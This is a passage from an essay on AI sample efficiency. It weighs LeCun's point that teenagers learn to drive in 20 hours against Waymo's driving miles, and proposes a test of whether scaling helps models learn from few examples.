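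Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing this evidence could show competitors how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Infobae notes two further weaknesses: the index of progress relies on tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

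### Twenty hours of driving practice

People's clearest remaining advantage is that they need little experience to learn something. Two days after Anthropic announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, LeCun pointed out that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. Companies have billions of hours of driving data, he wrote, but still no "level 5" car, one that can drive itself wherever a person could. According to NDTV, other users replied that the teenager has had 17 years of training and that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers.

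An article in Transformer reports that the system behind Waymo's robotaxis has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The article's writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving licence in Florida. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has driven at least 130,000 times as far on real roads alone.

A 17-year-old has also been awake for about 100,000 hours. At the same average speed, Waymo's real miles amount to nearly 7 million hours, or about 70 times as many. Two billion simulated miles would raise the ratio to more than 700. Counting the teenager's earlier life therefore removes most of the gap, but a large one remains, especially since teenagers spend few of those hours watching traffic.

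The remaining figure is still a poor measure of how much driving Waymo's system needed in order to learn. Many of its miles are ordinary trips by a system that could already drive. A robotaxi company also has to prepare for dangers so rare that most new drivers never meet them. A count of the teenager's waking hours, meanwhile, leaves out evolution, which produced a brain suited to moving around and anticipating what other people will do.

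The second reply is right that robotaxis are useful, but it doesn't answer LeCun's point about efficiency. A better answer is that GPT-6 Astra and GEN-1.5 also learn new tasks quickly after long preparation, as the teenager does after childhood. So far, though, the models have needed far more data for that preparation than the teenager, at least in language.

### When inefficiency is a barrier

Inefficient learning is less of a problem when many copies can share what one system has learned. Two hundred million miles of practice would be far too much for a single taxi, but across a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 it comes to 20,000 miles per car, and any car added later needs no practice. People each have to learn to drive from scratch, so a million learners who practise for 50 hours each need 50 million hours in total, several times the hours Waymo's cars have driven on real roads.

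Inefficient learning becomes a barrier when the necessary experience doesn't exist and can't be simulated. If a disease has only 200 known patients, a method that needs 10,000 cases can't learn to treat it. A 13-fold fall in the cost of computing makes the 200 records cheaper to analyse but doesn't supply more cases. The same applies to a company deciding whether to enter a market that has just appeared, or a government facing a new kind of crisis.

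Scaling might still help if it teaches models to learn more from each example. Kaplan and colleagues found that, up to a point, larger networks needed less data to reach the same loss. But they measured text prediction, which doesn't settle how well a pretrained model can learn an unfamiliar subject. To test this, researchers could train a series of models with increasing amounts of compute, then give each the same 200 cases from a field that none of them had seen. If the larger models learned steadily more from those cases, added compute would be providing the efficiency that LeCun says is missing. If their results levelled off well below those of human specialists given the same cases, more compute of the same kind would not be enough for that task.
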